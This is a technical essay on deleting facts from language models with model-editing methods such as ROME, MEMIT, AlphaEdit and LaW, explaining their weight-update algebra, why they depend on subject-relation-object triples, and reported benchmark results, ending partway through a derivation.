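# Limits of subject-relation-object triples for deleting knowledge from language models at scale

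## What is a triple, and why is knowledge deleted one triple at a time?

Knowledge deletion, which much of the literature calls unlearning, means changing a trained language model so that it no longer gives out some piece of information. *Large Scale Knowledge Washing* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives private details, toxic material and copyrighted text as reasons for deletion, and cites the lawsuit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI over the newspaper's articles. Privacy law is another reason. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Union's data protection regulation and California's consumer privacy act have drawn attention to a "right to be forgotten", under which individuals can ask for the removal of their personal data.

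Sorting out the offending text before training would take enormous human effort, and retraining a large model afterwards can cost too much, so researchers alter the finished model. Many use gradient descent, running a series of small training steps that push the model away from the unwanted text. Other methods come from model editing, which originally aimed to correct outdated facts. These locate-and-edit methods pick the layers that seem to hold a fact and, instead of training, calculate new weights by solving an equation (a closed-form update). The main ones are ROME; its successor MEMIT, which handles many facts at once; and AlphaEdit, which refines MEMIT for long runs of edits. All three require a fact with a subject, a relation and an object, partly because of how language models work and partly because of how researchers learned to test them.

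### The feed-forward layer as a memory

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the input into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given token after a given layer is a hidden state. Each layer has two working parts. Attention brings information from earlier tokens into the state of the current one. The feed-forward part, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes each token's state on its own. Both parts add their output to the state, so that for token $t$ and layer $l$

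$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + a_t^{l} + m_t^{l}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the MLP. After the last layer the model converts the state of the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the paper that introduced ROME, use the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of". The model answers "Seattle" because a long series of such additions has given that word the highest probability, and an editor needs to know which additions did it.

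The MLPs are a plausible place to look, if only because they hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading each MLP as a memory. An MLP has two weight matrices with a simple non-linear function between them. In this reading, each row of the first matrix is a key, and the matching row of the second is its value. The layer multiplies the incoming state by each key and applies the non-linear function to get that key's coefficient. It then outputs the sum of the values, each weighted by its key's coefficient.

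To find out what the keys respond to, researchers randomly chose 160 keys from a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer. For each key, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings in the training text that produced the largest coefficients. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns in these examples and found at least one for every key. One key in the lowest layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the top layer responded to text about television shows. The researchers also converted each value into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether the top word matched the word that came next in the key's best example. In the lower layers it almost never did. In the upper layers it matched about 3.5% of the time, which is far above the chance rate of 0.0004% but still low.

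A single memory also does not hold a single fact. A typical input activates hundreds of the 4,096 memories in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every memory in it. "Key-value memory" therefore describes the layer's arithmetic more accurately than its storage of facts. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents the feed-forward layer as a module that forms keys from its input and gathers the associated values.

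Editing methods use a coarser version. ROME and MEMIT treat the whole second matrix as one table of associations, in which the key is the vector that enters the matrix and the value is the vector that comes out. One can then solve directly for the small change in weights that makes the matrix return a new value for a chosen key. ROME takes its key from the last token of the subject's name, because experiments on GPT-2 XL suggested that the model recalls facts about the subject in the middle-layer MLPs at that position. A method of this kind therefore needs the subject to be specified before it can make an edit.

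### Inserting a triple and deleting one

A triple is a fact in the form (subject, relation, object). *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), the MEMIT paper, uses (Michael Jordan, plays sport, basketball) as its running example. Language models take text as input, so someone has to write the triple as a sentence. The subject and relation become the prompt, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and the object is what should come next.

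Insertion means editing the model so that it gives a new or different object, such as baseball instead of basketball for Michael Jordan. The MEMIT paper sets four conditions for a good insertion. The model must assign a higher probability to baseball than to basketball. It must also do so when the prompt is reworded, for example as "What is Michael Jordan's sport?". It must still answer that Kobe Bryant played basketball, and it must keep writing normal English instead of repeating "baseball".

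Deleting a fact provides no new object to put in its triple. Wang and colleagues start from triples such as (James Gobbo, residence, Toorak) and want the model to give a random answer or none at all to the prompt "James Gobbo resides in". A method designed to insert facts can still delete them if it is given an artificial object. The simplest is the end-of-text marker, inserted so that the model stops where it would have produced "Toorak". Li and colleagues insert a refusal such as "I don't know", which they consider more trustworthy than random tokens or misleading phrases. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) argues more generally that editing and unlearning solve the same optimisation problem and differ only in the target, which is a corrected fact for editing and a neutral answer for unlearning.

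This kind of deletion adds something to the model. Wang and colleagues object that a model's capacity is finite, so writing a large number of empty facts into it may disturb its existing abilities. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that editing methods have become common baselines for unlearning, and classes their effect as suppression of behaviour for the specific facts they target. "Deletion" here therefore means that the model stops giving the answer, though a trace of it may remain in the weights.

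Deleting a fact by replacing its object with an end-of-text marker causes a problem when a prompt has several right answers. MEMIT does not allow a batch to pair the same subject and relation with two different objects, since the two insertions would conflict. A batch of deletions never breaks this rule, because every object in it is the same marker, but each edit then depends only on the prompt, not on the answer being deleted. For example, inserting the marker after "Marie Curie's occupation is" to remove the fact that she was a chemist would also suppress the fact that she was a physicist.

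### Why the unit is a triple

The mechanism explains why the editor needs a subject, and it partly explains why the whole field works in triples, though a sentence or a paragraph would seem a more natural unit of deletion. Much of the reason is that the triples already existed. Wikidata, the free database that the Wikimedia Foundation launched in 2012, stores its statements as an item, a property and a value, and by 2025 it held about 16 billion triples.

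*Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017) showed how cheaply such a database can be turned into questions for training systems to extract facts from text. Earlier data sets had needed a new question for each fact, so the cost rose with every example. Levy and colleagues instead had crowd workers write questions for each relation, such as "Who is x married to?", which works for any x. The work covered 178 relations and cost roughly $1,250. After checking, 1,192 question templates for 120 relations remained, and filling in the names produced more than 30 million examples. Editing researchers later adopted the collection, called zsRE, as a standard test of whether an edit had worked.

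Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, used triples to test what language models know. By their definition, a model knows the fact (Dante, born-in, Florence) if it can fill the blank in a sentence that expresses it. The largest part of their LAMA test used 41 relations from Wikidata, with at most 1,000 facts and one handwritten template for each. The best model, BERT-large, ranked the right word first for 32.3% of these facts on average. The figure was 74.5% for one-to-one relations such as "capital of", but 24.3% for relations in which a subject can have many objects and an object many subjects.

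Their design choices shaped much of the later work. They scored only single-token objects, because longer answers depend on decoding settings, which obscure the measurement. They never tested whether a model could supply the relation, because a relation can be worded in many ways and it is unclear which wordings should count as correct. That left the subject and relation as the question and the object as the answer, and ROME and MEMIT divide a fact the same way. Later probes continued to draw their relations from Wikidata. One of them, *BEAR* (2024), lists easy comparison between data sets as a benefit.

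Petroni and colleagues found that a different template sometimes drew out an answer that theirs had missed, so they called their scores a lower bound on what a model knows. A low estimate is cautious in a study of knowledge, but it can make deletion look more complete than it is, because a model that fails on the tested template may still answer a different one.

Triples also make it possible to look up control questions in a database, which can't be done for a paragraph of prose. To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records, each specifying a false fact to insert. They began with an existing collection of triples whose subjects, relations and objects all appear in Wikidata, then queried Wikidata for other subjects with the same relation and object. For example, an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris should not change the model's answer about where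 the Louvre is. Each record includes ten prompts about these other subjects, as well as two paraphrases of the edited prompt.

Triples are also easy to count. Wang and colleagues assembled a deletion list of 332,036 triples from Wikipedia, and MEMIT's reputation for scale is based on inserting up to about 10,000 triples in one batch.

Triples drawn from knowledge bases have limited coverage because many facts, especially common-sense ones, have never been catalogued. Levy and colleagues give the example of "deciphered", the relation between Turing and the Enigma code, which is too specialised for the usual databases. A bare triple also has no room for qualifiers, which Wikidata's editors attach to statements to record details such as the year in which a population figure held. A triple also runs in only one direction. The ROME paper reports that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in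 Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need two separate edits. That finding concerns insertion, but if deletion behaves the same way, removing Toorak as the answer about James Gobbo would leave Gobbo available as an answer about Toorak.

### Four requests that do not arrive as triples

People seldom phrase deletion requests as triples. A publisher may want a model to stop reciting an article when given its opening words, a behaviour researchers call memorisation. A triple can't capture the article's exact wording or the order of its sentences, because it records only what a sentence asserts. The model could stop answering questions about who won an election and still reproduce the article that reported the result.

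If a private person wants everything about her removed, the triples would have to cover every detail the model can connect with her name, including details she doesn't know it can produce. Public data sets are little help in drawing up that list, because they cover people like James Gobbo, a governor of the Australian state of Victoria, and mostly leave out the people with the strongest claim to be forgotten. Longer lists can also harm other knowledge. In the experiments of *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026), which deletes whole subjects by editing many facts about each, more edits generally improved forgetting but often did more damage to neighbouring knowledge.

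To represent a procedure, such as the steps for breaking into a certain kind of computer system, a triple would have to capture the order of the steps and the conditions under which each one applies. Someone could write (step 3, comes after, step 2), but "step 3" occurs in many sets of instructions, so a key computed from it would not identify a specific procedure. The evidence behind ROME does not help here, since Meng and colleagues state that they did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

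The broadest deletion request covers a hazardous field of knowledge, such as whatever would help someone make a biological weapon. The triples would have to capture every fact that contributes to the danger, leave out those needed in medicine, and also capture the skill of putting the facts together. Deleting that skill is awkward because Wang and colleagues count a deletion as successful only if the model keeps its reasoning ability.

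## Where do the subject and the relation enter the weight update?

In ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the subject of a triple determines the key, and the relation affects only the value written for that key. Two facts about one person therefore share a key, so an update that changes the matrix's output for one also changes its output for the other. This follows partly from the algebra of the update and partly from language models processing text from left to right.

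### Fitting new pairs into an old matrix

The update changes the second weight matrix of an MLP, $W$, which ROME and MEMIT treat as a table of keys $k_i$ and values $m_i$. The matrix holds these pairs if $Wk_i$ comes out close to $m_i$ for each one. When there are many more pairs than a key has entries, no matrix can match them all exactly. The best compromise is the one with the smallest total squared error:

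$$W_0 = \arg\min_{W} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert W k_i - m_i \rVert^2$$

If the keys form the columns of a matrix $K_0$ and the values form the columns of $M_0$, this $W_0$ satisfies the normal equation of least squares, $W_0K_0K_0^T = M_0K_0^T$. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues assume that training leaves $W$ at this optimum for whatever pairs the layer holds, although training adjusts all the weights together to predict text rather than fitting $W$ to those pairs by least squares.

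Now add a batch of new pairs, with keys $K_1$ and values $M_1$. The changed matrix $W_0 + \Delta$ should fit the old and the new pairs together, which gives a second normal equation. Write $C$ for $K_0K_0^T$. By the first normal equation, the old values enter only through $W_0C$, so the second one reads

$$(W_0 + \Delta)(C + K_1K_1^T) = W_0C + M_1K_1^T$$

The term $W_0C$ appears on both sides and cancels. Write $R = M_1 - W_0K_1$ for the gap between the values the editor wants and the values the matrix returns now. Then

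$$\Delta = RK_1^T(C + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$$

Nobody has a list of the old pairs, but the solution needs only $C$, which describes how the old keys are spread out. Meng and colleagues estimate it by running 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text through the model, averaging $kk^T$ over the keys that appear, and multiplying the result by a constant $\lambda$, which sets how much weight the old pairs get relative to the new ones. They use a $\lambda$ of 15,000 for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. In their tests, a higher $\lambda$ protected other knowledge and fluency but weakened the edits, and the combined score peaked at around 10,000.

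ROME inserts a single pair $(k_*, v_*)$ and demands an exact fit for it, $(W + \Delta)k_* = v_*$, while disturbing the old pairs as little as possible. Its solution is

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{k_*^TC^{-1}k_*}$$

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) presents ROME and MEMIT as versions of one objective. ROME imposes the new fact as an equality constraint, while MEMIT relaxes the constraint to an additional squared-error term, which lets it solve for a whole batch of facts at once.

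### The key comes from the subject

These equations work for any keys and values, so the link to a triple depends on how the editor computes them. For the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements in three ways to find where it recalls a fact. The first run left the model unchanged. The second added random noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. The third kept the noise but restored one hidden state to its value from the first run. Restoring the last subject token's state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the MLPs contributed up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6.

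ROME therefore reads the key at the last subject token, as the average

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here $s$ is the subject's name, $x_j$ is a short random prefix that the model generates, and $k(\cdot)$ is the vector that enters $W$ at the last token of $s$. ROME uses 50 prefixes, each 2 to 10 tokens long, because this vector varies with the text before the name. MEMIT uses the same formula in every layer it edits.

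The relation does not appear in this formula, and the usual prompt could not add it, because the relation comes after the subject. In a GPT-type model, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the prompts "Ana resides in" and "Ana works as" produce the same vector at "Ana" in every layer. In "The residence of Ana is", the relation comes first and does affect the state at "Ana". The stored key still omits the relation, because the formula puts random text in its place, so the key computed from this prompt will differ somewhat from the stored one.

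The equations imply that the key corresponds to the subject entity and that the relation enters when the value is optimised. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) describes the update this way, whereas *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the key as encoding the subject and the relation together.

The same rule applies when there is no named entity. *CounterMoral* (2026) uses ROME to edit moral judgements and computes the update at the last token of the phrase that describes the action. Someone has to choose which phrase serves as the subject, and the words after it cannot influence the key.

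### The relation shapes the value

To find the value, the editor uses gradient descent on a vector and leaves the weights alone. MEMIT takes the hidden state $h$ of the last subject token at the last layer it will edit, adds a vector $\delta$, and adjusts $\delta$ until the model gives the wanted object after the full prompt:

$$\delta = \arg\min_{\delta} \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} -\log \mathbb{P}_{h+\delta}\left[\,o \mid x_j + p(s,r)\,\right]$$

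The prompt $p(s,r)$ contains the relation, for example "Ana resides in". In a deletion, the object $o$ is the end-of-text marker or a refusal. On GPT-J the search takes 25 steps, and MEMIT limits the length of $\delta$ to three-quarters of the length of $h$. This search takes most of the computing time. When Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J, finding the vectors took about 6.5 hours and solving for the weights took 0.9 hours.

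The relation influences $\delta$ because the model has to produce the new object after the relation's words, but $\delta$ is still a vector at the subject's token. The ROME paper hypothesizes that the middle MLPs recall many properties of the subject and add them to its state, and that attention in the upper layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt. After the edit, the state at "Ana" contains the change whether the prompt continues with "resides in" or "works as". The search did not test the second prompt, so it does nothing to keep Ana's occupation intact.

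ROME has a partial safeguard, a second term that penalises any change in what the model predicts after "Ana is a". MEMIT's published objective has no such term. The usual tests would not detect the damage, because CounterFact's control prompts use the same relation with other subjects.

MEMIT then divides the change among several layers, since small changes to the weights tend to make edits more robust. On GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. In general, layer $l$ receives the share

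$$r^{l} = \frac{z - h^{L}}{L - l + 1}$$

where $L$ is the last edited layer and $z = h + \delta$ is the target state. Each edit alters the input of the layers above it, so MEMIT recomputes the keys before every step. Editing more layers improved all the main scores in the MEMIT paper, while editing late layers gave considerably worse results. The keys in all six layers still come from the subject's last token.

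### Ana and Ben

A small example shows what this does to a deletion. Suppose the keys have two entries and $C$ is the identity matrix $I$. Ana's key is $(1, 0)$ and Ben's is $(0.6, 0.8)$, so the two overlap. Let $r$ be the change in the layer's output that would delete Ana's place of residence. Written with the key as a column $k$, MEMIT's update is

$$\Delta = r\,k^T(I + kk^T)^{-1} = r\,\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac{1}{2} & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

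Ana's output moves by only $r/2$ because $C = I$ gives the old memories as much weight as the new one. Ben's output moves by $0.3r$, although the edit doesn't target Ben. ROME's exact fit would move Ana's output by the full $r$ and Ben's by $0.6r$, so Ben's output moves 60% as far as Ana's under either method.

The edit does not change the layer's output for a prompt with the key $(0, 1)$. Such a prompt might describe Ana without naming her, perhaps as "the owner of the corner bakery". If the layer returned her address for that description before the edit, it still does afterwards.

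Now suppose Ana wants her occupation deleted too, and the two deletions go into one batch. Each has its own target change, $r_1$ and $r_2$, but the two columns of $K_1$ are identical. The update moves her output by

$$\Delta k = (r_1 + r_2)\,k^T(I + 2kk^T)^{-1}k = \tfrac{1}{3}(r_1 + r_2)$$

This blends the two changes and meets neither target. Giving the old memories less weight would not help, because the change in output approaches the plain average of $r_1$ and $r_2$ as $C$ shrinks towards zero. ROME's condition has no solution here, since $Wk$ cannot equal two different vectors. ROME would have to make the edits one after the other, and the second would replace the vector the first wrote.

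MEMIT's rule against conflicting requests does not cover this case, because Ana's two requests have different relations. The harm from the blend depends on how closely $r_1$ and $r_2$ agree. Two deletions that both aim at the end-of-text marker may agree more than two insertions with unrelated objects, but the algebra does not determine this, so testing it requires experiments that delete many facts about one subject.

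### What AlphaEdit's projection adds

AlphaEdit deals with the change to Ben. MEMIT trades the accuracy of the new pairs against the preservation of the old ones, and Fang and colleagues argue that after many rounds of editing the new pairs win and the model breaks down. They therefore allow an update to move only in directions that the old keys do not use. The keys for 100,000 triples from Wikipedia form $K_0$. AlphaEdit computes the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^T$ and keeps those whose eigenvalues are close to zero, with $10^{-2}$ as the cut-off. From these it builds a projection matrix $P$ for which $PK_0$ is approximately zero. An update of the form $\Delta P$ then leaves the output for every key in $K_0$ almost unchanged, however large it is. The solution becomes

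$$\Delta P = RK_1^TP\,(K_pK_p^TP + K_1K_1^TP + I)^{-1}$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, which the method also tries to protect.

In the example, the protected sample contains only Ben's key. The table shows how each method changes the layer's output.

| Method | Ana, one deletion | Ben | Key $(0,1)$ | Ana, two deletions together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | $r$ | $0.6r$ | $0$ | no solution |
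| MEMIT | $0.5r$ | $0.3r$ | $0$ | $0.33(r_1+r_2)$ |
| AlphaEdit, Ben protected | $0.39r$ | $0$ | $-0.29r$ | $0.28(r_1+r_2)$ |

The output for Ben no longer changes, but the output for the key $(0, 1)$ now does, because that key was not in the protected sample. Ana's two deletions still blend, since the projection treats identical keys identically. Deleting her facts one after the other instead weakens the second deletion, because $K_p$ then contains Ana's key and the term that protects earlier edits reduces any further change to her output. The second deletion moves the output by only $0.28r_2$, compared with $0.39r_2$ on its own.

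The published results for AlphaEdit concern insertion. Fang and colleagues inserted 2,000 CounterFact facts into the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3, 100 at a time. Afterwards, the model gave the new object a higher probability than the original in 98.9% of cases, against 65.7% with MEMIT. On control prompts about related subjects, the right answer had the higher probability 89.5% of the time before editing, 67.9% after AlphaEdit and 51.6% after MEMIT. The projection helps a good deal, but its guarantee covers only the sampled keys, not those of every related subject.

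Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same scores at 2,000 insertions, then continued to 10,000. At 5,000, all four models they tested preferred the new object only 48% to 49% of the time, which is about chance. GPT-J was back at 97.8% by 10,000, but they could not tell whether this was a real recovery or an artefact of the evaluation. On two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, the method failed even at 2,000 insertions, with 48.9% and 45.3%. For Gemma-2, they suspect a normalisation step after the MLP, which rescales the layer's output, whereas the derivation assumes that a weight change adds directly to the hidden state. They also point out that the guarantee depends on reading the key at the right token.

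*ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a recent method designed for deletion, applies a projection to the other side of the matrix. It multiplies $W$ from the left by a matrix that removes the component of the output in the direction of the original value, and it steers the forgotten key towards a neutral target such as the end-of-text marker. The key is again the average at the last subject token over random prefixes. The removed value is what the layer returned for that key, so it is the same vector for every fact about Ana. The relation can affect the update only through the neutral target.

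### When the subject's key shifts

The example used one fixed key for Ana, but people refer to the same person or place in many ways. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) examine how much the key changes with the wording. Their running example is an edit that places Slovenia in Antarctica and often fails when the prompt says "Republic of Slovenia".

When ROME or MEMIT edits one fact in one layer, the output for some other key $k'$ moves by a fixed fraction of the change at the edited key $k_*$:

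$$\beta = \frac{k'^TC^{-1}k_*}{k_*^TC^{-1}k_*}$$

For Ben this fraction was 0.6. Yan and colleagues call the numerator the whitened similarity of the two keys and derive two conditions from it. The similarity must be high enough for the new answer to overtake the old one under every other way of naming the subject, and low enough to leave the existing answer in place for every unrelated key. Their proof assumes that a single attention layer links the edited layer to the prediction, so it describes the most direct route through the network. The two conditions conflict because an editor can make up for low similarity with a longer value vector, which also has a stronger effect on unrelated keys. Yan and colleagues found that value vectors were much longer after ROME edits than before.

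They measured the similarities in LLaMA-2, using subjects from CounterFact. Another language model wrote ten rephrasings of each subject. They also shuffled the tokens of each name and added 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text to the prompts. On a scale where the original key scores 1, rephrased and shuffled names mostly scored below 0.4, and some scored no better than random keys. With the added text, the scores ranged from 0.2 to 0.9.

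They then searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text and found many unrelated passages whose keys lay close to a subject's key. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage about career assists that ended in "Kobe", and the closest for the BMW Z3 was one that ended in "The Toyota Celica". Both conditions therefore fail when the key is the model's own hidden representation of the subject.

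The proposed remedy, the Robust Edit Pathway (REP), is a small trainable module placed after the keys. It learns from several rephrasings of a subject to move their keys towards the edited one, and a gate controls whether the shift applies to each token. The table shows how often LLaMA-2 gave the inserted object after a single insertion. None of the rephrasings, shuffles or added texts in these tests appeared in the module's training data.

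| Method | Original prompt | Subject rephrased | Subject's tokens shuffled | Unrelated text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100.0% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 89.8% |
| ROME with REP | 100.0% | 75.5% | 28.7% | 91.3% |
| MEMIT | 99.3% | 73.4% | 32.0% | 94.3% |
| MEMIT with REP | 99.4% | 84.4% | 45.2% | 94.2% |

Shuffling is a harsh test, since a scrambled name may no longer refer to anything, so I would put more weight on the rephrased names, where REP recovers less than half of the loss. With MEMIT, adding REP barely changed the share of related facts that survived the edit on LLaMA-2, but lowered it from 90.3% to 81.8% on Qwen2. Yan and colleagues tested only one insertion at a time because they found even a single fact hard to insert robustly.

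These experiments did not include deletion, but the algebra suggests that deletion would be affected at least as much. Yan and colleagues show that an edit leaves the old association in the matrix and counters it with a new value. If a reworded name receives only 0.4 of the counter-value, the model may give the old answer again. After a failed deletion, that answer is information someone asked to have removed, not just an outdated fact as after a failed insertion. REP is also a separate module, and anyone who holds the weights could switch it off.

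### Reading the key at the end of the prompt

An editor can avoid the shared key by taking the key from a different token. Wang and colleagues use the last token of the prompt in their deletion method, which searches for the weight change that most disrupts the layer's output for the unwanted facts. For the fact that OpenAI develops ChatGPT, they run "ChatGPT is developed by" through the model and take the vector at "by". The prompt up to this token contains both the subject and the relation, so both can affect the key.

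In the example, Ana's residence and occupation would then have different keys. If these were $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, MEMIT's update would move each output by half of its own target, and the two deletions would no longer blend.

The drawback is that the key now also depends on how the relation is worded. "ChatGPT is developed by" and "The company behind ChatGPT is" are prompts for the same fact, but they end in different tokens. When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at every combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL, the last subject token gave the best results. Edits with keys from earlier or later tokens generalized poorly to reworded prompts, affected other subjects, or both. They tested only insertions, on one model, so the results don't show whether the same token would be best for deletion.

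*Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) adapts ROME so that the key represents the relation rather than the subject. If such a key captured the relation alone, Ana and Ben would share a key for their residences, and deleting her address would also delete his. In practice, the representation of a relation word that follows a name also contains information about the name, so the keys would overlap only partially. Last-token keys are a natural candidate for deletion requests that involve free text, because every text has a last token and nobody has to mark the subject first.

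## How well does deletion work when the request is already a list of triples?

Deletion is most likely to succeed when the request is already a list of triples, because the editor knows which words name the subject, can write a prompt from the subject and the relation, and can check afterwards whether the model still gives the object. In the largest test of this kind, Wang and colleagues used their list of facts from Wikipedia. After deletion with their method, LaW (Large Scale Washing), GPT-2 XL still gave the right answer for 19.3% of the facts it had known, and GPT-J for 13.9%. On shorter lists, deletion ranges from nearly complete to very slight, depending on the benchmark.

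### Why deletion has no ready-made equation

MEMIT's equation adds new pairs of keys and values to the old ones. Wang and colleagues started from the reverse operation, which takes away the pairs for the unwanted facts and refits the matrix to the rest. Let $K_w$ and $V_w$ hold the keys and values of the unwanted facts, and $K_2$ and $V_2$ those of everything else. The change to the weights would then be

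$$\Delta = \arg\min_{\hat\Delta} \lVert (W_0 + \hat\Delta)K_2 - V_2 \rVert^2$$

This problem has a closed-form solution, but the solution needs $V_2$, the values that training fitted, and nobody can read those off the finished weights. The normal equation that cancels the old values in MEMIT's derivation also cancels $V_2$ here, which leaves

$$\Delta = (W_0K_w - V_w)K_w^T(C - K_wK_w^T)^{-1}$$

where $C = KK^T$ describes all the keys, as before. The only unknown left is $V_w$. The obvious estimate for it is $W_0K_w$, the layer's current output for the unwanted keys, but with that estimate the first bracket is zero and the update vanishes. Insertion avoids this difficulty because the editor chooses the new value.

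Wang and colleagues therefore gave up on reconstructing the matrix that training would have produced without the facts. LaW instead changes the layer's output for the unwanted keys as much as possible, within a limit on how much the output changes overall:

$$\max_{\Delta} \lVert \Delta K_w \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\lVert \Delta K \rVert^2}{\lVert K \rVert^2} \le \beta$$

The object of the triple does not appear in this formula. After "ChatGPT is developed by", the model should no longer say "OpenAI", but the formula does not specify what it should say instead. Wang and colleagues accept that it may name another company and suggest that further training could teach it to say "I don't know".

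LaW searches for the best $\Delta$ step by step, and the result depends heavily on where the search starts. When the search started from small random numbers, GPT-2 XL still answered 88.5% of the zsRE facts it had known and 91.6% of the CounterFact ones. When the search started from the update that MEMIT computes for inserting end-of-text markers, those figures fell to 0.1% and 12.6% under the same limit. Wang and colleagues suspect that a search with a random start gets stuck at a poor local solution.

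The algebra suggests another explanation for LaW's success. The formula rewards the total change across all unwanted keys, not a change for each of them. Its exact maximum uses the whole allowance on the single direction in which the unwanted keys stand out most from the others, and such an update could leave most of the facts in place. If so, much of LaW's success comes from its starting point, MEMIT's solution, which already spreads the change over the whole list. LaW takes its own keys from the end of the prompt, but because it starts from MEMIT's solution, it still depends on the subject's last token.

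### Forty thousand facts at once

To build the large list, Wang and colleagues extracted about 16 million triples from a Wikipedia dump and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite one million of them as sentences. Only 332,036 became usable facts. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, could answer 26,896 of these, and GPT-J could answer 40,182. Wang and colleagues deleted only the facts each model knew, which was still several times the 10,000 that Meng and colleagues inserted with MEMIT.

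Applying the same procedure to zsRE and to the true facts in CounterFact gives two smaller tests. The table shows the share of known facts each model could still answer.

| Deletion list | Model | Facts known before | Still answered after MEMIT | Still answered after LaW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | GPT-2 XL | 1,212 | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| zsRE | GPT-J | 1,951 | 5.5% | 0.0% or 4.5% |
| CounterFact | GPT-2 XL | 3,680 | 19.3% | 10.9% |
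| CounterFact | GPT-J | 5,702 | 20.6% | 3.1% or 8.6% |
| Wikipedia | GPT-2 XL | 26,896 | 29.7% | 19.3% |
| Wikipedia | GPT-J | 40,182 | 25.4% | 13.9% |

Two cells each show two figures because the paper's main text and appendix disagree. With the appendix figure, LaW has almost no advantage over MEMIT for GPT-J on zsRE. LaW's advantage is clear on the Wikipedia list, but between 5,000 and 6,000 known facts remained in each model.

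Part of LaW's lead may come from the settings. For the Wikipedia list, Wang and colleagues ran MEMIT with $\lambda$ at 100,000, far above the 15,000 in the MEMIT paper, and a higher $\lambda$ weakens the edits. LaW then started from MEMIT's solution and could disturb the other keys up to 10% more. A lower $\lambda$ might have narrowed the gap, but with some harm to the model's other abilities.

Deletion reduced those abilities only a little. Wang and colleagues averaged the accuracy on three tests: predicting the last word of a story, choosing a plausible ending for a scene, and answering school science questions. For GPT-J, the average fell from 65.6% to 64.4% after MEMIT and 63.9% after LaW. For GPT-2 XL, it fell from 51.1% to 50.3% after MEMIT and 48.3% after LaW. They describe the tests as measuring reasoning ability that does not rely on prior knowledge, although school science questions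 do rely on it. They also tested GPT-2 XL on 1,000 other Wikipedia facts, where its score for overlap with the right answer fell from 0.085 to 0.074 after LaW. The starting score was so low that this test could hardly have detected serious damage.

Gradient-based deletion did much worse at this scale. When Wang and colleagues trained the models to make the unwanted sentences less likely, neither could recall any of the facts, but both scored about 17% on the three tests and no longer produced usable text. Ordinary fine-tuning to predict the end-of-text marker left GPT-J with only 1.6% of the facts but cut its average test score to 48.7%. These results favor locate-and-edit methods for long lists, at least over these simple forms of training.

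### Short lists on newer models

A shorter list is not necessarily safer. Li and colleagues used editing methods to insert refusals for 40 facts that Llama-2 7B learned in its original training, then measured what share of the words in the right answer appeared in the model's output. After ROME or MEMIT, the score was at most 0.02 for the deleted facts, but also at most 0.04 for facts that should have stayed, because the model had stopped working. AlphaEdit did better, scoring 0.08 for the deleted facts and 0.69 for the others. But when it was used to delete only 20 facts, which the model had learned by fine-tuning on synthetic contracts, the score for the facts to keep was 0.25.

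GPT-J remained usable after 40,182 deletions with MEMIT, so the length of the list alone cannot explain Llama-2's failure. The two experiments differ in model, target and settings, and the published results do not separate the effects of these differences. When Wang and colleagues adapted MEMIT to Llama-2 7B, its success rate for edits did not exceed 0.75, compared with more than 0.96 on GPT-2 and GPT-J, and they kept to the older models. The largest deletion test is therefore weak evidence about how well deletion works on newer models.

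Lin and colleagues tested ZeroUnlearn, which they presented at the ICML conference in 2026, on Llama-3.2 3B, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-3 4B. The matrix $D$ by which ZeroUnlearn multiplies $W$ should move the unwanted keys $K_f$ from their old values $M_f$ to neutral ones, $M_n$, and keep the keys $K_0$ of 100,000 sampled entries at their values $M_0$. Lin and colleagues construct a projection $P$ that strips the directions of $M_f$ from any vector, and then solve for

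$$D = P(A + W)W^T\left(W(B + I)W^T\right)^{-1}$$

with $A = M_nK_f^T + M_0K_0^T$ and $B = K_fK_f^T + K_0K_0^T$.

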